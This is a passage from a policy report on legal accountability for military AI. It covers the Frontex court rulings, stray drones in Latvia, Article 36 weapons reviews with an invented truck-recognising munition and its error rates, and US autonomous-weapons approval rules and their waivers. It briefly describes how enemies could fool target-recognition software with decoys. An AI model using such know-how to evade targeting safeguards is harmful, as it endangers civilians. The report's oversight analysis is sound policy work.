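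In December 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union (2025) overturned that decision. It reasoned that people in such a position can hardly collect evidence, especially without their phones, while Frontex probably has some. Requiring conclusive proof could therefore give the agency "de facto immunity". If a claimant gives a detailed, specific and consistent account, the General Court must now investigate and seek Frontex's records. If nothing rebuts the account, the General Court must accept that the incident happened and that the claimant was there.

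Frontex argued that it had received no information about the incident. The judges replied that Frontex had two operations under way in the area, so it could not rely on ignorance without explaining it. But a court cannot order an agency to produce footage it never recorded. Citing a report by the EU's anti-fraud office, Hamoudi argued that Frontex had moved its aircraft to avoid witnessing such incidents.

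On the same day, the Court of Justice ruled on the case of a Syrian family of six whom Greece and Frontex had returned to Turkey in 2016. The court's *Joint return operations* (2025) explains that the General Court had treated Frontex as a provider of technical support. The Court of Justice held that Frontex must check that a return decision exists for every passenger, and that both Greece and Frontex can be liable for abuses on a flight. In eucrim's *ECJ rules on Frontex obligations in joint return operations and pushbacks*, the lawyer Cornelia Riehle concludes that nobody can now regard Frontex as merely a technical support unit.

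The judges sent both cases back to the General Court without awarding any money. Hamoudi must still show that Frontex committed a serious breach and that the breach caused his harm. The rulings rest on duties that EU law gives to Frontex, so they would not bind a NATO country that passed a wrong location to a neighbour's drone crew. Such a country might argue, as Frontex did, that it supplied only technical support, but a court would have reason to be sceptical after the Frontex judgments.

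### The drones that brought down a government

A Latvian minister resigned in May 2026 over damage caused by drones that Ukraine had launched. The Latvian Ministry of Defence's *Unmanned aerial vehicles from russia enter Latvian airspace* (2026) reports that three drones entered Latvia from Russia early on 7 May and that one later left. Police concluded that the other two had hit an oil depot in the city of Rēzekne, according to NV's *Latvia*. They damaged four empty tanks about 40 kilometres from the border and injured nobody. *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation* (Höller, 2026) reports that Ukraine confirmed on 10 May that the drones were its own and said that Russian electronic warfare had diverted them from targets in Russia.

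Latvia's defence minister, Andris Sprūds, resigned the same day. The prime minister, Evika Siliņa, had called for him to go because the anti-drone systems had not been in place quickly enough, according to AFP's *Latvian defence minister resigns following drone incursions* (2026). Officials first said that shooting the drones down might have endangered people on the ground. The commander of the armed forces later admitted that sensors had missed the first drone, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian drones crashing in Latvia trigger a government crisis* (2026). Siliņa's coalition then collapsed, and she resigned four days after Sprūds, according to Kyiv Post's *Latvian PM Quits Days After Defense Minister Resigned Over Stray Ukrainian Drones*.

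Sprūds therefore answered for Latvia's air defences, though nobody had to prove that faster deployment would have stopped the drones. He was also under other pressures. An election was five months away, the coalition partners were already quarrelling, and in April he had survived a vote in parliament to remove him by 50 to 43. He was held politically responsible within three days, but political responsibility is a poor guide to who was at fault. The army's own inquiry later found shortcomings and disciplined nobody, according to LA.LV's *Pārbaude par dronu incidentiem, kas “gāza valdību”, noslēgusies*. Its report is classified, but it led the government to start changing the rules on compensation for damage.

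Latvia's defence ministry held Russia responsible. European Pravda's *How the Ukrainian drone incident brought down Latvia's government* (2026) recounts that Ukraine apologised and offered help. If Latvia had made a legal claim against Ukraine, Kyiv could have pleaded force majeure, which excuses a state when an unforeseen event beyond its control makes it impossible to comply with the law. That plea would have been weaker in May than in March because several drones had already strayed into the Baltic states.

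AI may have played a part. European Pravda's *Latvia suggests AI component may have caused stray Ukrainian drones to hit* (2026) reports that Modris Kairišs, head of the Latvian military's centre for unmanned systems, noted that both drones hit the same point. He suggested that their software had searched for targets and found tanks that looked like those in Russia, but nobody has confirmed this. If he is right, jamming brought the drones to Latvia and software selected the tanks, so no person chose to hit them. The responsibility gap would still be small, because Ukrainian commanders had sent target-seeking drones through heavy jamming near a friendly country.

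A drone hit the chimney of Estonia's Auvere power plant on 25 March, and prosecutors closed the case in October, according to Daily Baltic's *Probe finds no evidence of deliberate attack in Auvere drone incident* (2026). Investigators found no sign of a deliberate attack, but the explosion had left too little wreckage to show where the drone came from. Even after consulting Ukrainian experts, they could not establish its origin or who was responsible.

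## Legal review of new weapons

A legal weapons review happens while a state can still redesign a weapon, restrict it or refuse to buy it, whereas an investigation can start only after something has gone wrong. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires this review but lets each government choose its own method and keep the result secret.

### What Article 36 requires

The duty covers the "study, development, acquisition or adoption" of any new weapon, means or method of warfare. The state must determine whether using it would break international law "in some or all circumstances". If every use would be illegal, the weapon can't enter service. If only some uses would be, the state must restrict its use, as Buchan (2026) explains in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*.

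The duty applies in peacetime and begins when a state or its contractor first studies the weapon, although an early check can be brief. A government that buys a finished weapon must do its own review and can't rely on the opinion of the manufacturer or another country. Reviewers consider the weapon's normal or expected use, not every possible misuse. On Buchan's reading, they must apply every rule of international law that binds the state, including human rights law, though lawyers disagree about whether the review must cover human rights law.

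The ICRC notes in its guide to legal reviews that Article 36 does not specify how to carry one out. It doesn't require a standing committee, so a single official, or even a commander in the field, could conduct the review. The campaign group also called Article 36 (2016) pointed out that states need not show their reviews to anyone and that no international body checks them. Some governments proposed an international review body while drafting the Protocol in the 1970s, but the idea won little support, according to the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025).

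### Who carries out reviews

More than 170 states have joined the Protocol, including Russia and China but not the United States, Israel, India, Pakistan, Iran or Turkey. Far fewer states seem to do the reviews. The latest available estimate, which Buchan cites, is "fewer than 20", but it dates from 2019 and covers only countries whose reviews are public knowledge. In a compendium, the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2017) described the procedures of nine countries: the United States, New Zealand and seven European countries, including Britain, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden.

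The United States and Israel review weapons as a matter of policy and do not accept that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I binds them. Goussac and Liivoja (2026), in *Legal Reviews of Military AI*, argue that such states are still legally required to review them. Article 1 of each of the four Geneva Conventions obliges states to "ensure respect" for the law of armed conflict, and a state that fields an AI system without checking it has not taken a reasonable step to prevent violations. Buchan agrees that this duty requires a check before use, but considers it narrower than Article 36 because it covers only the law of armed conflict and does not require a review during early research. On this reading, the duty would not require a country outside the Protocol to ask whether its soldiers could lawfully use the weapon at a peacetime border.

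### Reviewing a drone that has learned to recognise trucks

Suppose an army wants to buy a loitering munition with software trained on photographs to recognise military trucks. An operator sets a search area, and the munition attacks any truck it recognises there.

The reviewer first establishes the weapon's intended use, which is to destroy supply convoys behind the front. No treaty specifically bans such a weapon, so the reviewer then asks whether soldiers can use it in line with the general rules, above all distinction. That depends on how often it mistakes civilian vehicles for military ones.

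The test photographs must be new to the software. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, requires three separate datasets. Developers train the model on the first and use the second to see when it has learned enough. A separate team uses the third to verify the result. If the test and training photographs came from the same film, the munition could score well just by recognising scenes from its training.

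The manufacturer reports that the munition misidentifies 1.4 percent of civilian vehicles, a figure invented for this example. The table breaks that figure down by weather. Its last column assumes that the munition passes 20 civilian vehicles on each flight and that its errors are independent.

| Test conditions | Civilian vehicles shown | Mistaken for military trucks | Error rate | Chance of at least one mistake per flight |
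|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer daylight | 1,000 | 5 | 0.5% | 10% |
| Snow | 200 | 12 | 6% | 71% |
| All tests | 1,200 | 17 | 1.4% | 25% |

The munition is far more dangerous in snow than the average indicates. The number of tests also matters, because a system that makes no mistakes in *n* independent tests could still plausibly have a true error rate as high as about 3/*n*. After 200 snow tests without a mistake, the true error rate in snow could therefore still be as high as about 1.5 percent. Showing that it was below 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 tests without a mistake.

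No treaty sets an acceptable error rate, so the reviewer has to advise on how the army can reduce the danger. The approval might forbid use in snow and require a surveillance drone to check the road for civilian traffic shortly before launch. If that check cut the number of civilian vehicles from 20 per flight to one, the chance of a mistake in summer would fall from 10 percent to 0.5 percent. The army could write these conditions into its rules of engagement, but a busy operator may forget them. Building them into the weapon is safer where possible, and JSP 936 suggests limits on area, time and function.

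The reviewer cannot decide in advance whether a particular strike will be proportionate, because that depends on what the commander knows at the time. Buchan therefore sees the review partly as advice to commanders. In one example, an autonomous vehicle with a machine gun distinguishes soldiers from civilians well at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less well otherwise. The reviewer can give commanders a checklist of those conditions. If no workable set of conditions would make the weapon lawful, the reviewer should reject it.

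### Why a good test result may not last

JSP 936 requires developers to define the conditions a system is designed for and to test it at and beyond the limits of those conditions. An enemy has good reason to push the system past those limits. Enemy soldiers could drape their trucks in civilian tarpaulins or, in Buchan's example, alter a school bus so that the software classifies it as a military transport. They will also look for tricks that the testers did not know to try.

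Reviewers also disagree about how well they must understand the software. Buchan warns that without a technical explanation, a good record of telling soldiers from civilians "may be more luck than judgement". The UK Ministry of Defence accepts that nobody may be able to explain an individual decision and relies on performance and testing instead. The ministry's position is reasonable if the tests closely match the conditions of use, but an explanation becomes more valuable when conditions change. A reviewer who knew that the munition recognised trucks by the dark lines of their wheels could have predicted trouble in deep snow, which summer tests would not have revealed.

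Software updates make legal review harder. Suppose the enemy starts hiding trucks under nets, and the manufacturer retrains the munition on photographs of netted trucks. The new version finds more of these trucks but also attacks covered farm trailers. Its warhead, range and purpose are unchanged, so it is unclear whether the army now has a "new" weapon.

Buchan holds that a material change makes an existing weapon new, and that the law does not require continuous review. Software that defended a state's own networks would need another review if it could now attack an enemy's, but a drone that became lighter and burned less fuel would not. The retrained munition falls between these examples, but it should count as materially changed because its first approval relied on an error rate that may no longer be accurate. Britain said in 2016 that it would review a system again after "any change"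 in its use or capability. JSP 936 requires developers to retest both old and new behaviour after an update, partly because retraining can make a model lose skills. It does not specify which test results must go back to the lawyers.

If the munition kept learning during use, nobody would have reviewed the version that attacked. A reviewer could forbid this by approving only a fixed version. Some armies would resist this restriction because, like units in Ukraine, they modify drones quickly and often near the front. The ICRC held an expert meeting on this kind of decentralised development in Kyiv in April 2026, according to *Legal Review of Weapons in the Context of Decentralized Development* (2026), a notice from the Harvard research programme HLS PILAC.

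The reviewer also depends on the manufacturer for much of the evidence. Goussac and Liivoja list trade secrets, fear of liability and classification among the reasons why a state may not get it. If the manufacturer hands over only the overall figure of 1.4 percent, the reviewer will not learn about the snow. A state's power to demand the full results is greatest before it signs the contract. In *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, Goussac and Boulanin (2026) urge governments to settle at that stage what suppliers must deliver and prove, and to keep the ability to test suppliers' claims independently. They warn that governments in a hurry to buy AI may skip the steps that make it lawful.

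### Britain, Australia and the Netherlands

British military lawyers carry out the country's Article 36 reviews, and JSP 936, a Ministry of Defence directive, adds wider rules for AI. Project teams must take legal advice at the start and at later stages where relevant. They also rate each project's ethical risk, which determines who must approve it. The ministry's second most senior official approves projects with severe or critical risk, or refers them to ministers in exceptional cases. The rules give special attention to AI used in physical attacks. If a system in service behaves outside acceptable bounds, its users must withdraw it until officials at the right level have reviewed it.

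This arrangement has two weaknesses. Teams base the rating on the risk that remains if all safeguards work as intended, so an optimistic team could avoid senior approval. The ministry also calls many of its requirements an "aiming point or ideal end state", because it was still developing the tools to meet them, and it lets teams adapt rules they cannot follow.

Australia puts more emphasis on the whole life of a weapon. The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) requires staff to seek legal advice at the earliest opportunity when AI goes into a weapon, including advice on when Article 36 reviews are necessary. An internal rule that the department released after a freedom of information request requires a review before any new or "materially modified" weapon enters service. Staff must also consult lawyers at every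 formal decision point. Australia's 2024 review guide extends legal review of autonomous weapons to their time in service.

Australia also makes a named official accountable for each AI system. Before handing the system over, that official must record its risks, limitations and controls and explain them to the successor. In the truck example, this would make the ban on use in snow less likely to be lost when the munition moved from the purchasing office to an army unit. The policy lists parliamentary committees and auditors as outside checks, but a weapon can be used without their approval.

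In the Netherlands, an advisory committee within the defence ministry examines new weapons. According to Buchan, the Netherlands and Switzerland stated in a 2017 paper that reviewers of a missile must consider its targeting sensor if the sensor is a critical component. A Dutch reviewer would therefore have good reason to examine both a weapon and the cameras that feed it data.

All three governments publish something about how they review weapons, but Buchan finds that states often classify the reviews themselves. Neither JSP 936 nor the Australian policy names a system that a review changed or stopped. The British ministry declined to list which kinds of AI comply with its rules because, it said, compliance depends on how a system works rather than on what it does. Public refusals may be few because lawyers object early and get designs changed before there is anything to refuse, but outsiders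 can't tell whether this happens or whether the lawyers never object.

### Software and sensors that may escape review

Article 36 covers "means" of warfare as well as weapons. Buchan uses the term for equipment that is not a weapon but directly affects a force's offensive capability. By that test, Israel's Lavender and Gospel need a review because they help people choose targets, even though people make the final decisions. Software that maps terrain or helps a ship navigate does not need one. The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, so a program that drafts target lists might fall outside its reviews.

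A border surveillance tower that sends alerts only to border guards is not a means of warfare. If the army sends the same alerts to an artillery unit in wartime, the tower starts to help select targets, even though its software has not changed. A review process that covers only new equipment or code would miss this, so connecting the tower to the artillery unit should itself trigger a review. The reviewer would need to know how often the tower mistakes a tool for a rifle.

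On NATO's eastern flank, that information may belong to another country. If a German interceptor relied on a Latvian sensor, Germany could not properly review the interceptor without Latvia's test results. JSP 936 partly addresses this problem by requiring British officials to satisfy themselves that foreign AI and data meet British policy before using them.

In their earlier article for the Lieber Institute, Goussac and Liivoja suggest that reviewers ask what a system does and whether international law regulates that function, rather than argue over labels. This approach would require review of target-ranking software without anyone having to prove that it is a weapon. It could also require review of a very large number of harmless programs unless reviewers gave priority to those that influence whom the army attacks.

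### From war to border policing

The second gap concerns systems that pass from one user to another. Suppose the truck-recognition software passes its review for use in war, and a border agency then adopts it to identify smugglers' trucks. Article 36 concerns warfare, so it does not require a new review when the agency buys the software. The agency may still have duties under domestic law, but civilian AI laws often exempt security work.

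The rule works better when civilian technology moves into military use than when the reverse happens. Buchan argues that police surveillance software needs an Article 36 review as soon as a state sees a military use for it. JSP 936 likewise requires extra testing when the British forces buy a civilian autonomous system. It does not require a police force or border agency to do extra testing when it buys a military one.

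The original review may offer limited protection. If Buchan is right that reviewers must apply human rights law, they could consider peacetime use. Goussac and Liivoja think reviewers may need to do so when a system operates below the threshold of armed conflict. But reviewers assess a weapon's expected use, and an army may never have told them about the border. Even thorough reviewers would have checked whether the software could tell soldiers from civilians. Border guards need to know whether someone poses a threat to life, which the tests never measured.

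The case is easier when soldiers bring the system to the border themselves. The Australian policy covers both the law of armed conflict and human rights law, and the British rules require teams to re-examine human control when the context of use changes. Neither covers a civilian border agency. A review could close much of this gap by stating that its approval applies only to armed conflict and lapses if another agency takes over the system.

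### Repeating reviews and sharing standards

The strongest objection to reviewing every update is the workload. Suppose an army has 20 AI systems and updates each one every two weeks, which makes 520 reviews a year. If each review takes a lawyer five days, the army needs about 12 lawyers working 220 days a year. Reviewing every update would also delay urgent repairs, including those that make a weapon safer.

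Automatic tests could reduce the burden. The original reviewer could specify the tests and the highest acceptable error rate for each condition, and the army could run them after every update. If only one update in ten exceeded a limit or changed the intended use, the lawyers would have to do 52 full reviews, or 260 days of work. Tests from last year might not contain this year's decoys, so the army would also have to add new cases from the field, keep them secret from the developers and bring the lawyers back at set intervals.

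Secrecy makes it harder for states to share standards. If an army published the finding that its munition fails in snow, an enemy would know when to move its vehicles. Goussac and Liivoja accept that states can withhold results and technical details, but want them to disclose when they review a system and which standards they apply. Goussac and Boulanin go further and ask governments to publish what they expect of suppliers, including acceptable error rates, documentation and test methods. These general expectations reveal much less than the results for one weapon. Allies who share a sensor network could exchange the results in confidence.

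Some governments already compare their review methods. Australia has convened three expert meetings on reviewing autonomous weapons since 2023, and officials described their national practices at the latest one, according to *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025). Participation was voluntary, so the meetings could help willing states improve but could do little about states that don't review weapons.

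The group Article 36 argues that reviews cannot replace international rules, because states may read the law narrowly and reach inconsistent results. Goussac and Liivoja also accept that a national review can't settle how much human involvement the law should require. Common test methods would still show more clearly where states disagree. If two countries ran the same tests on the truck-hunting munition and only one approved it, they would know they disagreed about the law or acceptable risk, not about how often the munition hits the wrong vehicle.

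## How the United States approves autonomous weapons

In addition to legal review, the United States requires senior Pentagon officials to approve some autonomous weapons before formal development starts and again before troops can use them. This requirement is in Directive 3000.09, which is Pentagon policy rather than law, so the Pentagon can rewrite it without asking Congress. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive within 90 days.

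### Who signs, and what they check

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current version of the directive, requires approval from three officials before development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must sign both times. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding.

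Before development, the officials check that the weapon's design lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. They also check that the developers have a test plan and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, tests under realistic conditions must have shown how the weapon performs, trained operators must be able to understand its controls, and lawyers must have finished their review. The developers must also have demonstrated that they can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

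Early experiments need no senior approval. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official responsible for the policy, said in January 2023 that it does not cover science and technology work. Breaking Defense noted that even the most advanced American autonomous weapons programmes were still experimental at the time. Tests and exercises don't count as fielding, which means putting a weapon into operational use.

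An approved weapon needs both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or likely enemy countermeasures change so much that the approval no longer covers them. This rule is clearer than Article 36, which doesn't specify when an updated weapon becomes a new one. But someone must still decide whether a munition retrained on photographs of trucks covered with nets differs "substantially" from the old version.

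### Weapons that skip the senior review

The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons and several kinds of defensive and non-lethal autonomous weapon. The table applies these rules to six examples.

| Weapon | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that homes in on a truck its pilot selected | No | Semi-autonomous, if it has no autonomous mode |
| Loitering munition that attacks any enemy radar | Yes | Selects its own targets and is not defensive |
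| Supervised gun that shoots down drones attacking a staffed base | No | Local defence against a fast or massed attack by objects |
| The same gun, set to fire at people | Yes | The exemption covers only "materiel", meaning equipment |
| Supervised gun that protects a robot vehicle from drones | No | Defends an unmanned vehicle against objects |
| Jammer that chooses which drones to jam | No | Non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment |

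These exemptions cover much, but not all, of what soldiers might use on the US border with Mexico. The military task force there found that smugglers were using nearly all the drones it saw to scout. A scouting drone is not obviously carrying out a "time-critical or saturation" attack, so a gun that selected such drones as targets by itself would arguably need senior approval, while a jammer that did the same would not. An autonomous sentry gun aimed at people would need approval anywhere.

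The 2023 revision added the exemption for defending unmanned vehicles. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy researcher at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that "the word 'defending' is doing a ton of work". In Kallenborn's example, a robot dog that carries supplies has an autonomous cannon for self-defense, moves near enemy tanks and fires on them. The directive allows the cannon to engage only equipment, but tanks usually have people inside.

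The revision also extended the exemption for base defence to networks in which the weapon and the place it protects are far apart. Breaking Defense concluded that such a weapon could keep firing if the network failed and no supervisor could see what was happening. The glossary casts doubt on this because it requires an operator-supervised weapon to be designed so that its operator can stop it even when the system fails, and it includes jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure. A weapon that kept selecting targets after losing its only link to a supervisor would arguably no longer qualify for the exemption, though the next version of the directive could make this explicit.

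### Testing duties and the urgent waiver

Weapons that skip the senior review must still pass tests, whichever route the Pentagon uses to buy them. Testers must assess them in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt, and must look for unexpected behaviour. After the initial operational tests, further tests must confirm that software changes have not weakened critical safety features. The directive defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives, but it sets no maximum error rate.

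Much of this work depends on the Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation, who sets test standards and judges whether the weapons the office oversees have met them. The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. That cut could lead the office to test fewer weapons or test each one less thoroughly, even if the directive stayed the same.

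The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". Any of the four officials who take part in the review may ask for a waiver. Human Rights Watch lists this power among the directive's significant loopholes, and it does remove senior scrutiny when people are in a hurry and most likely to make mistakes. But the waiver covers only the section on senior review. The duties to test a weapon and review its legality appear elsewhere, so a weapon that skips the senior review should still go through both. The directive does not define "urgent" or limit how long a waiver may last.

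### A review that may never have taken place

A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that by 2019, when the policy was seven years old, the Pentagon had never required a weapon to go through the senior review. The publication reasoned that either no proposed weapon had met the criteria for review or any that did had received a waiver.

CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a think-tank paper from shortly before the 2023 revision, argued instead that the requirements were so demanding that no part of the Pentagon had even tried to get the signatures. If that is right, the review acted as an informal ban and may have kept useful weapons from the military. If the exemptions and the semi-autonomous label covered everything the Pentagon wanted, the review was too narrow to check much. Each explanation could be true of some weapons,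 but the public record does not show which.

To make the process usable, the 2023 revision added a flow chart and a permanent working group to advise the officials. Paul Scharre, who helped write the original policy, said that programme managers had not known whom to ask or how to start. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association thought the new text was meant to give them "a green light".

The Pentagon has since disclosed less. In September 2023 it told DefenseScoop (2023) that it could not comment on the review process for any particular weapon. Officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Whiplash, a project to build autonomous armed jet skis, could eventually qualify as one, according to Just Security.

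In June 2026, an unnamed official said that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. This is hard to reconcile with the directive, which expressly provides for weapons that select and engage targets without an operator, or with the Patriot batteries of 2003, which fired in automatic mode unless somebody stopped them. The official may only have meant that a person always decides to switch the weapon on.

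### What the Pentagon must tell Congress

Congress has added a reporting duty in each of its last three annual defence acts.

| Defence act | What the defence committees must receive | When |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, section 251 | A description of any change to the directive, with reasons | Within 30 days of the change |
| 2025, section 1066 | A report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons | Every year to 31 December 2029 |
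| 2026, section 1061 | Notice of each waiver, with its rationale, the weapon and the expected duration | Within 30 days of the waiver |

Section 1061 of the U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* applies to "any successor directive", so the Pentagon cannot avoid its requirements by renaming the policy. It also added legal reviews to the subjects that the annual reports must cover. Those reports must also include weapons that received a waiver, according to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026).

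The public may learn very little from this process. The waiver notice must be unclassified, but it goes to congressional committees, and the law does not require anyone to publish it. Outsiders will hear about a waiver only if the Pentagon or someone in Congress discloses it. The Pentagon may also put details in a classified annex. The main notice might then include the fact that a drone received a one-year waiver because of an urgent threat, but not how often the drone mistakes a bus for a military truck.

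Congress also learns of a waiver only after the deputy secretary has granted it. If the deputy secretary had granted one on the first day of the war with Iran, the Pentagon could lawfully have waited 30 days to report it, while American forces struck thousands of targets.

The waiver law does not cover decisions that a weapon is exempt or only semi-autonomous, although these decisions let a programme avoid the senior review. The directive requires officials to document these decisions before development and again before fielding, so the Pentagon should have records that it could share with the committees. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the law does not require a further notice if a waiver lasts longer than expected, and that an old waiver might not appear in later annual reports. They suggest requiring updates for extended and open-ended waivers.

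### The rewriting of 2026

Pressure to rewrite the directive came from a wider push for speed. In an AI strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026, Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over fully autonomous weapons followed in February.

Trump's 5 June memorandum, NSPM-11, also requires an annual review of the directive. The White House wants the new text to reflect AI's rapidly changing capabilities and respect the chain of command. The text must also fit the memorandum's general policy of removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and ensuring that AI systems are reliable and controllable. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, but it does not identify which barriers are unnecessary. It also requires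 a classified annex, so some rules may stay secret.

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) presented the memorandum as a way to give soldiers the best AI while ensuring responsible use. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, argued that it "pays lip service" to rights. The memorandum's wording allows the new directive to be either stricter or looser, so the directive's text will matter more than the order to write it.

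A week later, Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona and a Marine combat veteran, sent Hegseth a letter with six questions about a rushed revision (Office of Sen. Ruben Gallego, 2026). Gallego asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, including strikes recommended by decision-support software, and how it would protect civilians in countries that host American forces. He also asked whether allies knew about autonomous weapons on their territory, and who was working on civilian harm.

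Gallego also asked about sabotage. An enemy that learned how to fool an American weapon could make it hit an ally's town, hoping the ally would then close its bases or airspace to US forces. This is plausible given events in Latvia, where stray Ukrainian drones helped bring down a friendly government without injuring anyone. A deliberate attempt could do far worse. Gallego asked for answers by 26 June and had received none when he spoke to NOTUS the week after sending the letter.

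The 90 days ended on 3 September. The Pentagon had apparently published no revised directive by early December, so outsiders cannot say what a new version would change. The revision may be late, or it may be finished but unreleased. If it is finished, the 2024 defence act would require the Pentagon to notify the committees within 30 days, but not to inform the public.

### The House and Senate proposals

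The House and Senate armed services committees put rules on autonomous weapons into their drafts of the 2027 defence bill. The House committee approved its draft on the day Trump signed NSPM-11, and the Senate committee finished its own five days later.

The House draft would give the Pentagon a year after the bill becomes law to update its policy. The update would have to include procedures for identifying the people who authorise, supervise and stop each use of force. An investigator could then start with a list of names, which would have helped in most of the cases where responsibility was hard to establish.

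Beyond weapons, the House draft would require guidelines for AI that can "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. This covers software for planning operations, developing targets and choosing the weapon for each one. The guidelines would very probably cover Maven, and might cover a border tower's label if soldiers used it to choose targets.

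Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, called this a "big change". He argued that a conventional planning staff has built-in checks because specialists with different knowledge must agree, whereas nobody may be able to reconstruct why a program recommended a target. William Bender, a retired Air Force general, welcomed oversight but worried that Congress would be slow to loosen restrictions as the software improved. The House wording is broad but calls only for guidelines, so it would not necessarily require three senior officials to approve every update to a planning program, which would be unworkable.

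The Senate draft is more detailed and would write the existing senior review into law, so a future defence secretary could not simply delete it. Autonomous weapons would need a way for operators to stop them, a fail-safe that allows manual control, and records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. The Pentagon would also have to keep a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses are especially useful because they show how a weapon goes wrong before anyone dies. If crews had studied such cases, they might have avoided the second Patriot shootdown in 2003. The draft would also ban using AI to decide to launch a nuclear weapon.

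The Arms Control Association notes that the Senate draft largely endorses autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The draft also relies on the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" without specifying how much judgment is appropriate. Basumallik and colleagues find it unclear whether the urgent waiver would remain.

Putting the rules into law would make them harder to weaken but harder to correct. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator from South Dakota, told NOTUS that a policy can be outdated six months after its adoption. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that a detailed law could expire after one or two years, so that Congress would have to review it. Horowitz, now outside government, is fairly relaxed about the Pentagon's revision because he expects the military to want reliable weapons. He still wants Congress to protect the human role in decisions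 about force.

None of this appears to have become law yet. Congress was still weighing chip export controls for the bill on 3 December, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls*. The final text could take parts from either draft or leave the subject out.

### Faster approval for counter-drone weapons

The Pentagon has sped up approvals for counter-drone weapons without waiting for the new directive. Hegseth signed a memorandum on 28 September, and the Pentagon released it on 2 October. It mainly targets radio-frequency permits, safety reviews and software approvals (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*). The memorandum orders a single process to cut software approval times from months to days or weeks, but only for systems that testers have already validated.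 The task force JIATF-401 will collect hazard assessments and technical data so that the services don't repeat the same work.

These changes could make reviews faster and better. If the Army has already found that an interceptor's fragments are dangerous within 300 metres, the Air Force has no reason to spend three months finding this out again.

The corrected memorandum of 5 November is more worrying because of its effect on the people who review weapons. Each delay or denial that officials log as a "risk of inaction" also goes to the task force. Vincent reports that completed legal reviews now reach the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's own legal adviser. An earlier version gave a deputy general counsel a role in coordinating fielding reviews, but the corrected one removed it.

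A reviewer may still refuse, and it is reasonable to record the downsides of refusing, but the memorandum apparently creates no similar record of the risks of approval. Reports will therefore include a safety officer's two-week delay of an interceptor, but not a hasty approval unless something goes wrong. The adviser who passes on the legal reviews also works for the organisation that wants the weapons sooner. These ordinary reviews matter more because most counter-drone weapons are exempt from senior review.

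### Autonomous Warfare Command

The Pentagon is also reorganising how it buys and uses drones. In June, Hegseth created a single portfolio manager for offensive and defensive unmanned systems (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). On 30 September he announced a four-star Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's drone operations together (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). The stated reason was that the Pentagon's purchasing system cannot keep pace with technology (Oliverio, 2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*).

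Under a Pentagon memorandum of 30 November, the command should reach initial capability by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Pentagon plans to consult Congress by the end of December on the command's powers to buy equipment and act partly like a military service, and to propose its first permanent commander by 7 January. A new unified combatant command needs authority from Congress, and the Senate committee's draft would require a similar command. If Congress does not act, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memorandum.

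A single command could improve oversight by collecting reports of failures from every service, running common tests and stopping one unit from buying a drone that another has already rejected. But it would also buy autonomous weapons, write the doctrine for them and press for their use, so its staff would have little reason to slow that work down. The milestones that Vincent lists cover guidance, careers, legal powers and a commander, but not testing or review.

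The directive offers a partial solution. It makes the military departments, the defence agencies and Special Operations Command, which buys some of its own equipment, responsible for testing weapons, arranging legal reviews and submitting the weapons for senior approval. Other combatant commands mainly have to use weapons as approved. If the new command gets power to buy weapons, the revised directive should give it the same duties as Special Operations Command and leave final approval to officials outside the new command.

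The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon body that buys and develops autonomous systems, started with $225 million in late 2025. The request for 2027 was about $54 billion, according to CSIS, 240 times as much. Even if Congress approves only part of that, the number of weapons that need checking is likely to grow much faster than the number of people who check them.

### Whether delay costs lives

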